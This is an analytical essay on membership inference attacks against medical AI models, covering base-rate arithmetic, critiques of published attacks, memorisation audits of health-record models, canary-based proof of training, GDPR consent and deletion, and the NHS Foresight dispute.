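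Domingo-Ferrer also warns that differential privacy strong enough to be meaningful can lower a model's accuracy by double digits. Knolle and colleagues expect smaller losses, but Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, point out that in healthcare even a 1% loss can have serious consequences, particularly for diagnosing rare diseases. On this view, a hospital that defends against an unrealistic attack makes its model worse for the patients it wants to protect.

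### When an attacker can be certain

Domingo-Ferrer imagines that Alice wants to know whether her neighbour Neil's record helped train a model. She knows a few facts about him, such as his age, postcode and job, and her attack indicates that a record with those values was in the training data. She can draw a certain conclusion about Neil only if the data has two properties:

- **It is exhaustive**, meaning that it covers everyone in the relevant population. Otherwise the record may belong to another man with the same age, postcode and job, and Neil can plausibly deny that he took part. If four men in town fit the description and Alice knows only that one of them is in the data, the chance that it is Neil is one in four.
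- **The matching records share the sensitive value.** If two records fit Neil and only one of them lists diabetes, Alice can't tell whether he has it.

Jebreel and colleagues describe a membership paradox. If the training data covers only part of a population, a person can deny being in it. If it covers the whole population, as a national census does, everyone is in it and an attacker has no need to test.

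Both ideas come from older work on publishing census and survey data. Statisticians often release a sample instead of the whole dataset, because someone who looks unique in the sample may match several people in the population. A smaller sample makes this more likely. They also try to ensure that people with similar identifying details differ in their sensitive ones. Domingo-Ferrer notes that a developer can get both protections fairly easily, since few training sets cover a whole population and confidential details usually vary.

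He observes that most published attacks used training data that was not exhaustive, and that records matching a target may well have had different sensitive values. Jebreel and colleagues checked 13 widely cited attacks, including the one by Shokri and colleagues on Texas hospital stays. None of the datasets was exhaustive, and none of the papers considered whether matching records shared the same sensitive value.

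This argument works well against Alice, who knows only a few facts about Neil, because another man could share his age and postcode. It works less well against an attacker who has Neil's chest X-ray, because no other man's X-ray would match it pixel for pixel. If the attack correctly identifies the image as a training example, Neil can't say that the image belongs to someone else. He can still say that the attack made a mistake, but how plausible that is depends on the attack's error rate, not on how much of the population the data covers.

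Membership can also reveal a diagnosis without exhaustive data when everyone in the training set has the same disease, the exception that Domingo-Ferrer allows. Participation in a cancer trial reveals the diagnosis even if the trial enrols only some of the country's cancer patients, and any records that match a participant necessarily share that diagnosis.

The demand for certainty is also a problem because insurers, employers and suspicious relatives routinely act on probabilities. Plausible deniability helps only someone who gets the chance to deny something. In Knolle's hypothetical case, the woman never gets that chance because the insurer raises her premium without telling her why.

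The paradox also settles part of the question by definition. Jebreel and colleagues count an attack as a real threat only if the training data is exhaustive, but they also hold that exhaustive data makes membership trivial. By these criteria, no membership attack could be a real threat, however accurate it was. Their stronger argument is about how often attackers would be wrong in practice.

### What a positive result is worth

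Most researchers test attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members. Outside the laboratory, members are usually a small minority of the people an attacker might be curious about, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct identifications. If p is the share of candidates who are members, the probability that a flagged person is a member is

precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

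where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Take the strict threshold from the first invented example, with a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An attack at that threshold is 50 times as likely to flag a member as a non-member. The table shows what happens when someone runs it on 100,000 candidates. The last column gives the ratio of true-positive to false-positive rate that an attack would need for 95% of its flags to be correct.

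| Members among the candidates | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a member | Ratio needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 50 | 98% | 19 |
| 10% | 500 | 90 | 85% | 171 |
| 1% | 50 | 99 | 34% | 1,881 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 100 | 5% | 18,981 |

Suppose a general hospital trained a chest X-ray model on 10,000 patients, in a region where a million people have had a chest X-ray. If an attacker tests X-rays from across the region, each person has a 1% chance of being in the training data, which rises to 34% if the attack flags their X-ray. Even a correct flag reveals little, because the attacker already has the X-ray. If the attacker knows that the X-ray came from this hospital, and that the hospital trained on half of its X-rays, a flag raises the chance from 50% to 98%. But the attacker then learns only that the hospital trained on the image, and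 nothing new about the patient's health, though a patient who never agreed to that use might care a great deal.

A model trained on a cancer trial is different, because everyone in its training data has had cancer. Suppose a company trained one on 1,000 participants, and an insurer has routine blood tests from 100,000 applicants, including all 1,000 participants. The share of members is again 1%, so the attack flags 149 people, of whom 50 were in the trial. A flagged applicant's chance of having had cancer is at least 34%, and somewhat higher in reality because a few of the other 99 will have had cancer too. Jebreel and colleagues, who require 95%, would class this attack as unreliable. But an insurer that raised premiums for all 149 would still expose 50 trial participants, and would penalise 99 people who were never in the trial.

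If the candidates were instead patients at a cancer clinic, half of whom had joined the trial, 98% of the flags would be correct. But the attacker would already know that the candidates had cancer, and would learn only who had joined the trial and perhaps, from its entry criteria, something more about their illness. The case that the risk is overstated is therefore stronger for models trained on ordinary hospital populations than for models trained on people with one disease that is stigmatised or expensive to treat.

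### Attacks on well-trained models

Jebreel and colleagues also argue that researchers have made attacks seem more effective by choosing easy targets. They tested 61 pairings of the 13 attacks with datasets against four practical conditions. Their thresholds are lenient toward the model's developer. For example, a model passes the overfitting test if it is at most ten percentage points more accurate on training data than on new data.

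| Condition | How many met it |
|---|---|
| The model was not badly overfitted | 10 of the 37 pairings with enough information |
| The model's accuracy was within 5% of the best available | 12 of 50 |
| At least 95% of flags would be correct if 10% of candidates were members | 16 of 61 |
| The attack was not very expensive to run | 5 of 13 attacks |

No pairing met all four. Some results fell sharply when corrected for realistic numbers of members. In the attack by Shokri and colleagues on a standard image collection, the share of flags that were correct fell from 97% to 78%, and in a later attack on a similar collection it fell from 94% to 63%.

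One result in the review, from medical data, is evidence that the risk is real. Against a model trained on the Texas hospital records, the likelihood-ratio attack found 33.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At those rates, about 97% of the records it flagged as members would be members if one candidate in ten were, and about 77% if one in a hundred were. Heavy overfitting probably explains much of that success, because other models in the review that used these records were 29 to 47 percentage points more accurate on training patients than on new ones.

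The condition on computation is the least convincing. Jebreel and colleagues rate any attack that needs two or more additional models as computationally demanding. But many diagnostic models are small, and Knolle and colleagues needed only one downloaded reference model to attack public chest X-ray models. Knolle and colleagues also trained their own models, which avoid the worst faults of the older studies.

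Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, tested how much good training helps by running the likelihood-ratio attack, with 256 reference models, against increasingly well-trained targets. The attacker had to choose a threshold using only the reference models. Earlier tests had often tuned the threshold on the target model's own scores for known members and non-members, which a real attacker would not have. The results below are for a collection of 60,000 small photographs, with the attacker aiming for one false positive in 100,000. Transfer learning means starting from a model already trained on a much larger collection, as many medical developers do.

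| How the target was trained | Accuracy on new images | Members found | Correct flags if 10% are members | Correct flags if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in earlier attack studies | 93.6% | 3.99% | 99% | 95% |
| With stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 0.22% | 91% | 67% |
| With those measures and transfer learning | 97.0% | 0.08% | 71% | 49% |

On average, the attack got weaker as the model became more accurate, which suggests that hospitals can improve accuracy and privacy at once. The results varied widely between target models, though. Jebreel and Sánchez did not use medical data. Parampottupadam and colleagues found memorisation in every medical foundation model they fine-tuned, so transfer learning doesn't remove the problem.

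Jebreel and Sánchez also ran the whole experiment twelve times, changing only the randomness of training. The attack flagged 4,833 images in at least one run, but only 367 in all twelve. They conclude that a single run is a poor guide to which records are vulnerable. That is a sound warning to auditors, but it offers less comfort to patients. An attacker targets the one model that a hospital released, and a patient detectable in that model is exposed even if the attack would miss them in the other eleven. Jebreel and Sánchez also say that moderately reliable flags can still give an attacker targets for further investigation.

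### How much of the record an attacker needs

Tonekaboni and colleagues approach the problem from the patient's side. They wanted to know how much an outsider must already know before a model reveals something harmful, and whether the model is then recalling a patient or only making a good medical guess. They designed six tests and tried them on EHRMamba2, a foundation model that they trained on coded records from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital data:

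1. **Trajectory.** They gave the model the start of a patient's history and measured how closely its continuation matched what really happened. Longer prompts gave closer matches, but the best matches were short sequences of routine laboratory tests, mostly with normal results.
2. **Sensitive diagnoses.** They removed every code directly related to a sensitive condition from the prompt, generated many continuations, and flagged the patient if the condition appeared in more than 30% of them.
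3. **Embeddings.** They trained a classifier to predict sensitive diagnoses from the model's embeddings. Its AUC stayed around 0.5, even when they let it learn from some of the training patients.
4. **Membership.** They scored 10,000 training and test samples by how much probability the model gave to the least expected entries. Members scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.
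5. **Perturbation.** They changed personal details in prompts that had produced a sensitive diagnosis, to see whether the prediction depended on them.
6. **Subgroups.** They repeated tests on people who are easier to single out, such as patients over 85 and those with a diagnosis or procedure that appeared only once in the training data.

The test for sensitive diagnoses shows how much prior knowledge matters. Each cell gives the number of patients flagged and the share of those flags that were correct.

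| What the attacker knows | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic demographics | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First 10 codes of the record | 6 (35%) | 49 (47%) | 8 (89%) |
| First 20 codes | 8 (44%) | 41 (59%) | 11 (73%) |
| First 50 codes | 23 (41%) | 162 (58%) | 202 (72%) |

Between 5% and 7% of the patients had each type of condition, so the flags were far better than guesses. But even with 50 codes, they identified only 2% of patients with the infectious diseases, 8% of those with substance abuse and 11% of those with mental health conditions.

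Some of the correct flags were reasonable medical inferences. In one case the prompt included a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might. The researchers were more worried about a prompt describing a 48-year-old with a history of falls who had gone to the emergency department and left soon afterwards. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations. A doctor might also consider alcohol after repeated falls, so this is not clear proof of memorisation either.

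The perturbation test is meant to settle such cases. If a model predicts hepatitis C for a patient aged 50 but not for an otherwise identical patient aged 49 or 51, it has probably memorised that person. For the two patients whose results Tonekaboni and colleagues discuss most closely, predictions were similar at neighbouring ages, which suggests that the model had learned a general pattern. However, age was the only demographic detail the model used, and so the only one they changed in these prompts. A model that had memorised someone's unusual sequence of diagnoses could give the same answer whatever age the prompt listed.

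The membership test was also fairly weak. It applied a single scoring rule to everyone, without using reference models to identify which histories are easy to predict. Earlier work on images showed that this kind of attack can miss nearly all the members that a stronger one finds.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* that there is very little risk of harm if an attacker must know the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests to extract anything. She reasons that someone with that much protected data has little reason to attack a model. This is probably the best argument that the risk is overstated, and it applies to most of the attacks in this field, which start from a complete record.

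This argument is weaker when the fact of membership is much more sensitive than the record the attacker holds, as with the routine blood tests and the cancer trial. It is also weaker when the attacker needs only a little information. In the same article, Tonekaboni warns that patients with unique conditions are especially vulnerable because they are easy to pick out.

### Weak results from health-record models

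Random labels avoid the problem of telling recall from medical inference, because clinical knowledge doesn't help a model guess them. For its canary test, *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* added a random label, A or B, to the end of each of 228,508 patient histories from MIMIC-IV. It used these histories to train a model built like GPT-2, an early language model, to predict the next entry in a patient's history. It then gave the model each history without its label and checked which label the model gave the higher probability.

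They ran the same check on patients whose histories and labels were not in the training data, so the model could only guess. To make sure the test could detect memorisation, they also deliberately overfitted a model on just 1,000 patients. The last column counts training patients for whom the model gave the correct label a probability above 75%, and those for whom it gave the wrong label a probability above 75%.

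| Model | AUC, training patients | AUC, other patients | Confident and right / confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, early in training | 0.512 | 0.503 | 0 / 0 |
| Full model, at its best | 0.549 | 0.500 | 1 / 1 |
| Overfitted model, 1,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.500 | 979 / 2 |

The overfitted model shows that the test works, and the full model shows weak memorisation spread over many patients. The rise from 0.009 to 0.036 in the share of memorised canaries is less alarming than it sounds, because the share counts patients for whom the model gave the right label a probability of at least 55%, minus those for whom it gave the wrong label a probability that high. At a threshold of 75%, the model favoured the right label for one patient and the wrong label for another, out of more than 228,000. This is the strongest evidence here against a hidden group of badly exposed patients,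 though canaries are not real patients.

The researchers also tried to extract depression diagnoses. They chose 300 training patients and 300 other patients, all with depression in their records. They gave the model just enough of each history to distinguish it from every other training patient's, and generated 20 continuations for each. At the model's best point in training, depression appeared in 16.4% of continuations for training patients and 16.8% for the others. The differences at the two other points were also small enough to be due to chance.

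A null result was fairly likely with this design. The prompts were short, so they contained few clues, and each continuation stopped after 1,000 entries. For about a third of the patients, the first mention of depression came after the thousandth entry in their record. The researchers acknowledge that the test doesn't rule out memorisation.

Attacks on Llemr, a language model that answers questions about patients' records, gave similar results. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from the model's training data against 10,000 held out of training. Their basic attack measured the probability the model assigned to each answer, on the theory that answers seen in training would get higher probabilities. The attack had an AUC of 0.539 and a true-positive rate of 1.46% at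 a false-positive rate of 1%, where guessing would give 1%.

They then had ChatGPT reword the questions and answers, since a real attacker would be unlikely to know the exact training text. The results barely changed, with an AUC of 0.540 and a true-positive rate of 1.59%. Attacks that looked only at the words to which the model gave the lowest probability reached an AUC of at most 0.549.

These figures look even weaker when base rates are considered. With a true-positive rate of 1.46% and a false-positive rate of 1%, a positive result would raise the probability that a record was in the training data from 50% to 59%, or from 1% to about 1.5%. That gain is too small to be useful to an insurer. However, Nemecek and colleagues describe the study as work in progress and did not use reference models, so a stronger attack might have found more. They also scored question-and-answer pairs one at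 a time, and a patient with many pairs in the training data might be easier to detect if an attacker combined them.

### Templates and copied notes

Counting memorised words can exaggerate exposure too. Ronaghi and colleagues counted generated text as memorised if it was part of a run of 30 tokens (words or parts of words) that also appeared in the target patient's training notes. When their prompts gave the patient's name, date of birth and appointment details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least one such run.

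Much of this text contained no information about the patient. Doctors often fill in templates with section headings and stock phrases, such as a statement that the patient has no chest pain or shortness of breath. These templates accounted for 36% of the memorised tokens, and for about 87% in the section that lists symptoms by body system. Nearly half of the memorised passages (45%) also appeared word for word in other patients' notes, and about 5% appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. An audit that reported only the 95.9% figure would suggest a severe privacy breach, even though many of the copied passages identify nobody.

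Copying text from one visit to the next also increases the risk to some patients. Ronaghi and colleagues think it probably makes the model more likely to memorise sensitive content. Of the memorised passages that were both clinically revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes.

Templates don't explain the sensitive diagnoses that the attack recovered. Given public facts about a patient, or even a name and a medication list, the attack worked about equally well on people inside and outside the training data. Given appointment details, training made its AUC 0.22 higher on average for people in the training data, and 0.32 higher for HIV diagnoses. An attacker could get those details from an appointment reminder, which is much easier to obtain than a dozen laboratory results.

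Base rates also reduce these figures, but only moderately. When the model's notes disclosed an abortion, the disclosure was correct 98% of the time in a test group where half the patients had had one. In the training data the share was 7.7%, and by the same arithmetic about 80% of such disclosures would be correct. The training data also still contained names, and a hospital that removed identifiers first would probably leak less.

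### The vulnerable few

Nearly all of these weak averages are consistent with the results of Knolle and colleagues, whose own attacks did little better than guessing across all records but detected a few patients almost every time. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits* also notes that aggregate measures may hide leakage from a small number of people. Neither that study nor the tests of EHRMamba2 and Llemr trained many models with and without the same real patient, so they could not give each patient a separate score.

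The base-rate argument is also weaker for these patients, because the 5% true-positive rate in the example is an average. The X-ray in the earlier worked example has an individual AUC of 0.96, and an attacker could detect it in 28% of the models trained on it at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attack is therefore 280 times as likely to flag this X-ray when it is in the training data as when it isn't. If the attacker starts with a 1% chance that the X-ray was in the training data, a flag raises that to 74%.

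Some of the critics' evidence suggests that the same group of records can stay vulnerable from one model to the next. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the images flagged by the attack changed greatly across the twelve runs, but the ranking of images from most to least vulnerable was much steadier. On average, two runs shared 330 of their 500 most vulnerable images, out of 50,000. In all twelve runs, 134 images were in the top 500, when chance alone would have left none.

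## Using membership tests as evidence that records were used without consent

A hospital that suspects a company of training on its patients' records can use a membership test more reliably than the insurer or the neighbour in the earlier examples. It holds the complete records and usually has a reason for its suspicion, such as an expired research contract, so the chance that a given record is in the training data is well above 1% even before the test. The attack's flags could therefore be nearly all correct for the hospital, even if the same attack would give an insurer mostly false alarms.

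Many researchers have proposed using membership inference to hold developers to account. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) define a training data proof as evidence that would convince a third party, such as a judge, that a developer trained a model on someone's data. They think the usual tests cannot supply one. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) points out that making such a claim differs from a privacy audit. In an internal audit, the model's owner runs the attack and already knows which records were in the training data, but when an outsider makes the claim, the owner has a reason to contest it.

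### Use, permission and promises

Even perfect proof that a patient's record was used would settle less than the patient might hope, because complaints about medical AI often combine three questions that each require different evidence.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What a membership test adds |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer train on this record? | Training logs, records of data transfers, the developer's own statements | Direct evidence, if its error rates are known |
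| Did consent or another legal ground cover that use? | Consent forms, opt-out registers, contracts, approvals, the law | Nothing |
| Does the model break a promise on which permission rested? | The wording of the promise, and tests of what the model reveals | Part of the answer |

Suppose a hospital tells a woman that researchers may use her mammograms for breast cancer research once it has removed her name. Years later, a test indicates that a company trained a model on one of them. The test score would be the same whether the hospital approved the use or the company stole the file. Only the consent form and the contract can show whether the company's product counts as breast cancer research.

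A positive result doesn't show that the hospital broke a promise to remove names, because whoever ran the test already had her mammogram and knew whose it was. But if the hospital promised that nobody could ever find out that she took part, a reliable positive result shows that the hospital broke that promise. An attack on sensitive diagnoses like that of Ronaghi and colleagues would be better evidence that de-identification failed, if it succeeded against a model trained on notes without names.

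### Why an outsider can't calculate the false-positive rate

Zhang and colleagues treat an accusation that a developer trained on a record as a statistical test. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the developer did not. To reject it, the accuser has to show that the model's behaviour would be very unlikely if that were true. The relevant false-positive rate is therefore the share of models trained without the record that the test would flag.

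Researchers can estimate that rate in a laboratory by training many models without the record, as Knolle and colleagues did. An outsider usually doesn't know what else is in a commercial model's training data or how the developer trained the model. Even with that information, the outsider couldn't afford to repeat the training of a large model.

Accusers have tried several indirect ways to estimate a membership test's false-positive rate. The most common is to run the test on records that the developer cannot have used, such as those of patients who first came to the hospital after the model was trained. If the test flags almost none of these records, its false-positive rate looks low.

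But this measures how often the test wrongly flags other patients, which may differ from how often it would wrongly flag this one. In an extreme example adapted from Zhang and colleagues, half of all models trained without Neil's X-ray are very confident about it, perhaps because it is a textbook case, and no model is confident about an X-ray from anyone else outside its training data. Tests on other patients would give a false-positive rate of zero, but the rate for Neil would be 50%.

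Later patients also differ from earlier ones. The hospital may have bought a new scanner or changed how it codes diagnoses, so a model may be more confident about older records even if it never trained on them. The heart-recording audit by Wang and colleagues had a similar weakness.

A mistaken false-positive rate can change the conclusion. If there is a 50% chance before the test that the company used a record, a flag at the strict threshold used earlier raises that chance to 98%. If the real false-positive rate is 2% rather than 0.1%, the flag raises it to only 71%.

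Some researchers compare records from just before the developer's stated cutoff date with records from just after it. Zhang and colleagues accept that this reduces the differences between the two groups, but it works only for records close to the cutoff. The developer may have collected the hospital's data years earlier, in which case the test examines records that were never candidates for training. Stated cutoff dates can also be wrong.

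Another idea is to compare the published version of a text with the author's private drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publication changes what a model learns. A model trained on the web without any of the Harry Potter books would still assign a higher probability to the name "Harry Potter" than to an alternative that J. K. Rowling might have chosen, because so many other pages mention it. Similarly, a model could recognise a rare scan that appeared in a journal article and then in lecture slides, even if its developer had never accessed the hospital's files.

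Near-duplicate records can also make a membership test misleading. If a woman consented to the use of one X-ray but not of an almost identical one taken the same afternoon, a test on the second image could easily come back positive because the model was trained on the first.

The argument is strongest against claims about huge commercial models. For a small diagnostic model, a hospital can train its own reference models and may estimate the false-positive rate reasonably well if it guesses the developer's data and methods correctly. The developer can still dispute those guesses in court, so I think a positive result on ordinary records works better as a reason to demand the training logs than as a substitute for them.

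### Planting canaries before sharing data

Zhang and colleagues propose a test that needs no guesses about the developer. The hospital supplies the randomness itself, before it shares anything:

1. It generates 1,000 synthetic patient records, any of which it is equally likely to use.
2. It picks one at random, adds it to the dataset as a canary, and keeps the other 999 secret.
3. When it suspects misuse, it submits all 1,000 records to the model and ranks them by how well the model predicts each one.
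4. If the canary ranks in the top 10, it concludes that the developer trained on the dataset.

If the developer never used the dataset, the model is independent of the hospital's random choice. At most ten of the 1,000 records can be in any model's top 10, so the chance that the hospital picked one of them is at most 10 in 1,000. The p-value, which is the probability of such a good rank if the developer didn't use the dataset, is therefore 0.01. In general, the false-positive rate for a canary in the top k of N candidates is at most k/N. The hospital doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data.

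A hospital that tested 200 models from innocent companies would expect about two of them to rank the canary in the top 10, a result with a p-value of 0.01. That p-value therefore does not mean that the company is 99% likely to be guilty.

A single canary may also affect the model too little to detect. With 20 canaries, each with its own list of 1,000 candidates, a hospital could count how many rank in the top 100 of their lists. If the company had not trained on the hospital's records, the expected count would be two. The chance of eight or more would be about 0.0004, even though none of the eight would be convincing alone.

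The random A or B labels in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) could serve the same purpose. If the scores follow bell curves, the best AUC in that test, 0.549, corresponds to favouring the right label about 53.5% of the time. That reveals almost nothing about any one patient. But if a hospital had labelled 5,000 histories at random and a company's model favoured the right label for 53.5% of them, chance alone would produce a result that strong less than once in a million tries, so it would be strong evidence that the company had used the dataset.

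Jebreel and Sánchez found that attacks also flag different records from one training run to the next. An attack might therefore miss a particular canary in a company's next version of a model, which is another reason to plant many.

Before sharing the data, a hospital should give an independent party the list of candidate records and its random choice of canary, so that the company can't claim the hospital picked the canary after seeing the model's ranking. It should fix the scoring rule at the same time. Its contract should guarantee access to the model's probabilities, because ranking 1,000 records from diagnoses alone is nearly impossible. Using a different canary for each recipient would help show whose copy leaked.

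Designing the canaries is harder, because they have to look ordinary enough to survive the developer's data cleaning but be distinctive enough for the model to memorise. Approved researchers should also know that the dataset contains a few synthetic patients, or they may include these patients in published statistics.

None of this helps with data that a hospital has already shared. A canary shows only that the developer trained on the hospital's file, or at least on the part containing the canary. If the developer removed some patients' records before training, perhaps because those patients had objected, the canary can't show whose records were removed.

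Zhang and colleagues also accept two other kinds of proof. One is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in text, such as a slight preference for words from a secret list. They report that tests can detect a watermark in a trained model even when only 5% of the training text carries it. Changing the wording of real clinical notes would be dangerous, so a hospital would probably have to watermark only synthetic notes.

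The other is extraction, in which the accuser gets a model to reproduce a long and unusual passage. Lawsuits over training data, such as the one by the New York Times against OpenAI, typically rely on this rather than on membership tests. Reproducing a stock phrase that recurs across many patients' notes does not prove that a developer used a particular patient's file. Extraction also cannot be used on a model that only returns a diagnosis, because such a model does not output passages of text.

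### When research needs no new consent

Proof that a developer used a patient's record does not settle whether the developer was allowed to use it. In Europe, the use may be lawful without the patient's consent. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) set out how the GDPR applies to such research. The board published them in draft in April and took comments until 25 June.

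A developer first has to show that its project is scientific research. The draft lists six indicative factors for deciding this, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*. Commercial funding does not rule a project out. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the board's examples include a drug company's clinical trial, which can qualify, and a retailer's analysis of its sales data for marketing, which does not. A company that trains a diagnostic model for profit could therefore qualify, depending on how it carries out the work.

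If the project qualifies, the presumption of compatibility described earlier applies, but the developer still needs a legal basis and, because the data concerns health, an exception to the ban on using sensitive data. Baker Botts' *EDPB issues draft guidelines for use of personal data for scientific research* lists explicit consent, an EU or national law, and the patient's clear decision to make the data public as exceptions.

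Whether broad consent covers a model depends largely on the wording. A patient at a heart clinic might agree to "research on cardiovascular disease". That would probably cover a model that predicts heart failure from her recordings, but probably not one that looks for signs of depression in them. It is harder to tell whether consent covers a foundation model, because developers pretrain it before they have decided on all its tasks. A hospital that expects to train one should probably say so on the consent form.

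Dynamic consent makes unauthorised use easier to prove because the hospital has a patient's dated answer for each project, which an investigator can compare with the training logs. The board allows a hospital to combine dynamic consent with broad consent.

The draft does not cover other EU and national laws specific to research and health data, according to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026). A country's rules on medical confidentiality may therefore still require consent, and patients have a separate opt-out under the European Health Data Space. The UK no longer follows the board. Its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is revising its research guidance after a 2025 change in the law, according to Privacy Laws & Business (2026).

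A negative membership test does not rule out unauthorised use either, because a company could copy the records without permission and then train a model that memorised very little.

### Withdrawal and deletion

A patient can later withdraw her consent. Under the GDPR, withdrawal does not make the earlier use unlawful, and the right to erasure has an exception where erasure would seriously impair research. Digital Watch reports that the board's draft covers these limits. But a patient may still want to know whether the model contains any trace of her record, and a developer may want to show that it no longer does.

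Deleting her record from the training file does not change a model already trained on it. The developer can retrain from scratch without the record, which takes a lot of computing for a large model, or try machine unlearning, which adjusts the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the record. A membership test seems like a natural check on either method, because if the attack worked before and fails afterwards, the deletion seems to have succeeded.

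Attacks fail on most records even when nobody has deleted anything. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer removed her X-ray. If the attack has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the table shows that she would learn little from a failed attack unless her record was very easy to detect before any removal.

| True-positive rate for her X-ray | Chance that the attack misses an X-ray still in the model | Chance that it is still in the model after a failed attack |
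|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 49% |
| 28% | 72% | 42% |
| 99% | 1% | 1% |

The middle row is the X-ray from the earlier worked example, which has an individual AUC of 0.96. Even for that unusually exposed patient, a failed attack lowers the probability only from 50% to 42%. An auditor can get stronger evidence by measuring the record's score before and after deletion, but for most patients there is little to detect at either point.

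Unlearning can also make the test miss a record without removing its trace from the model. A developer might train the model to be less confident about one specific X-ray, but the model's embeddings may still reveal that it was used, or a near-identical image from the same patient may remain in the training data. Wang and colleagues found that some heart-recording encoders leaked more through one kind of output than another, so testing only one kind is not enough.

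The adjustment can also go too far. In the earlier example, models trained without the X-ray averaged 0.5 on the logit scale, with a standard deviation of 0.6. If an "unlearned" model scored −1.5, the likelihood-ratio attack would classify the X-ray as a non-member. But that score is more than three standard deviations below the average, which suggests that the developer suppressed the answer. A sound deletion test has to check whether the score is typical of models trained without the record, which again requires comparison models that outsiders lack.

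Canaries provide some evidence of deletion. If they ranked near the top of their lists before deletion and are scattered evenly through them afterwards, the developer has probably removed their influence, but it may not have removed every patient's. The best evidence is a documented retraining run on a dataset that an inspector can check for the patient's record. Differential privacy offers a different assurance because it limits each record's influence from the start.

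### The Foresight dispute

A dispute over Foresight, an English health-record model, shows that a membership test can matter little in an argument about consent. Foresight is a generative model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history. An earlier version used about 1.5 million NHS records from London, according to ZME Science. In May 2025 its developers, mainly at University College London and King's College London, announced a national version. NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), one of the research centres behind the project, said that the model and the data would stay inside a secure computing environment run by NHS England.

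NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes training data from about 57 million people, covering more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. Some of it came from a collection of GP records that the NHS had assembled for Covid research.

GP leaders objected within weeks. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reported that the British Medical Association and the Royal College of GPs had not known that data collected for Covid research was being used to train an AI model. Their joint IT committee asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the ICO. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it, and said patient privacy was central to the project.

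Much of the argument was about who had approved what. In *NHS*, a written answer to Parliament, health minister Merron (2025) said the data came under an agreement between NHS England and a consortium of academic organisations. The agreement was for a Covid and heart disease programme led by the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK). Minutes from NHS England (2025) name 16 universities as the data controllers, the organisations legally responsible for the data.

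The campaign group medConfidential complained to the ICO in July 2025. In *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), it argued that HDR UK had approved Foresight through an internal process meant for the pandemic, and that the project had bypassed the independent groups that normally review requests for GP data. It also reported that in June NHS England sent HDR UK's other pending projects to its advisory group, which declined to support most of them.

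The project's researchers disclosed the Covid restriction at least once. *UK AI 2025* (2025), slides from one of them, says the data was available only for Covid-related research. The disagreement was over whether a general model of people's medical futures counted as Covid-related research.

A membership test would have added nothing on this point, because the developers had already announced whose records they used. The data cover almost everyone in England, so membership also reveals very little about any one person, as in the paradox described by Jebreel and colleagues.

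The test might have helped patients who had registered an opt-out with their GP to check that the model had not learned from their GP records. According to medConfidential, the GP collection left these patients out, but the NHS did not apply a separate national opt-out, because of an exception for the pandemic. Patients with a GP opt-out would need a test that could tell GP entries from hospital entries about the same person, and access to the model, which NHS England tightly restricts. For someone with only the national opt-out, a positive result would be expected, and whether the use of their records was lawful would depend on whether Foresight was really a Covid project.

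A test of the model would have been useful for the question about promises. NHS England described the data as de-identified. medConfidential replied that a woman who has given birth three or more times almost certainly has a unique combination of delivery dates, which links to everything else in her record. It also said that nobody had assessed how to prove that the model itself contained no personal data. A canary test could have started to address this if the team had planted canaries before training. The weak memorisation in the smaller health-record model is mildly reassuring, but that model was trained on about 228,000 histories, and it is uncertain how the result would carry over to one trained on roughly 250 times as many people.

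The ICO looked into the matter, but little of its reasoning is public. In September 2025 it released some of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight and withheld the rest, according to *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an entry in its log of information requests. The fullest account of the outcome comes from *The Adolescent Health Study* by medConfidential, the complainant. It says the ICO found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, after HDR UK said it had made no decisions about access. It also says the ICO accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a Covid project.

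medConfidential disputes both conclusions. Its main evidence is a preprint that the Foresight researchers published in August 2026, which tells people who want access to the data to contact HDR UK's data science centre first. According to the same preprint, the team had trained several versions of the model before the pause, including one on the full dataset, but had not yet asked to export any results.

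According to medConfidential, ministers issued a new direction in 2026 that allows researchers to use the GP collection beyond Covid. The direction changed the permission but left the model unchanged, so a membership test would give the same result before and after it, whatever the direction means for training that had already taken place.

The project was still on hold after the preprint appeared, and medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says that the researchers had not submitted it for approval and that the investigation report did not seem to be public. In all these accounts, the parties argued from agreements, minutes, press releases and the researchers' preprint. None of the accounts describes the ICO or anyone else running a membership test on Foresight.

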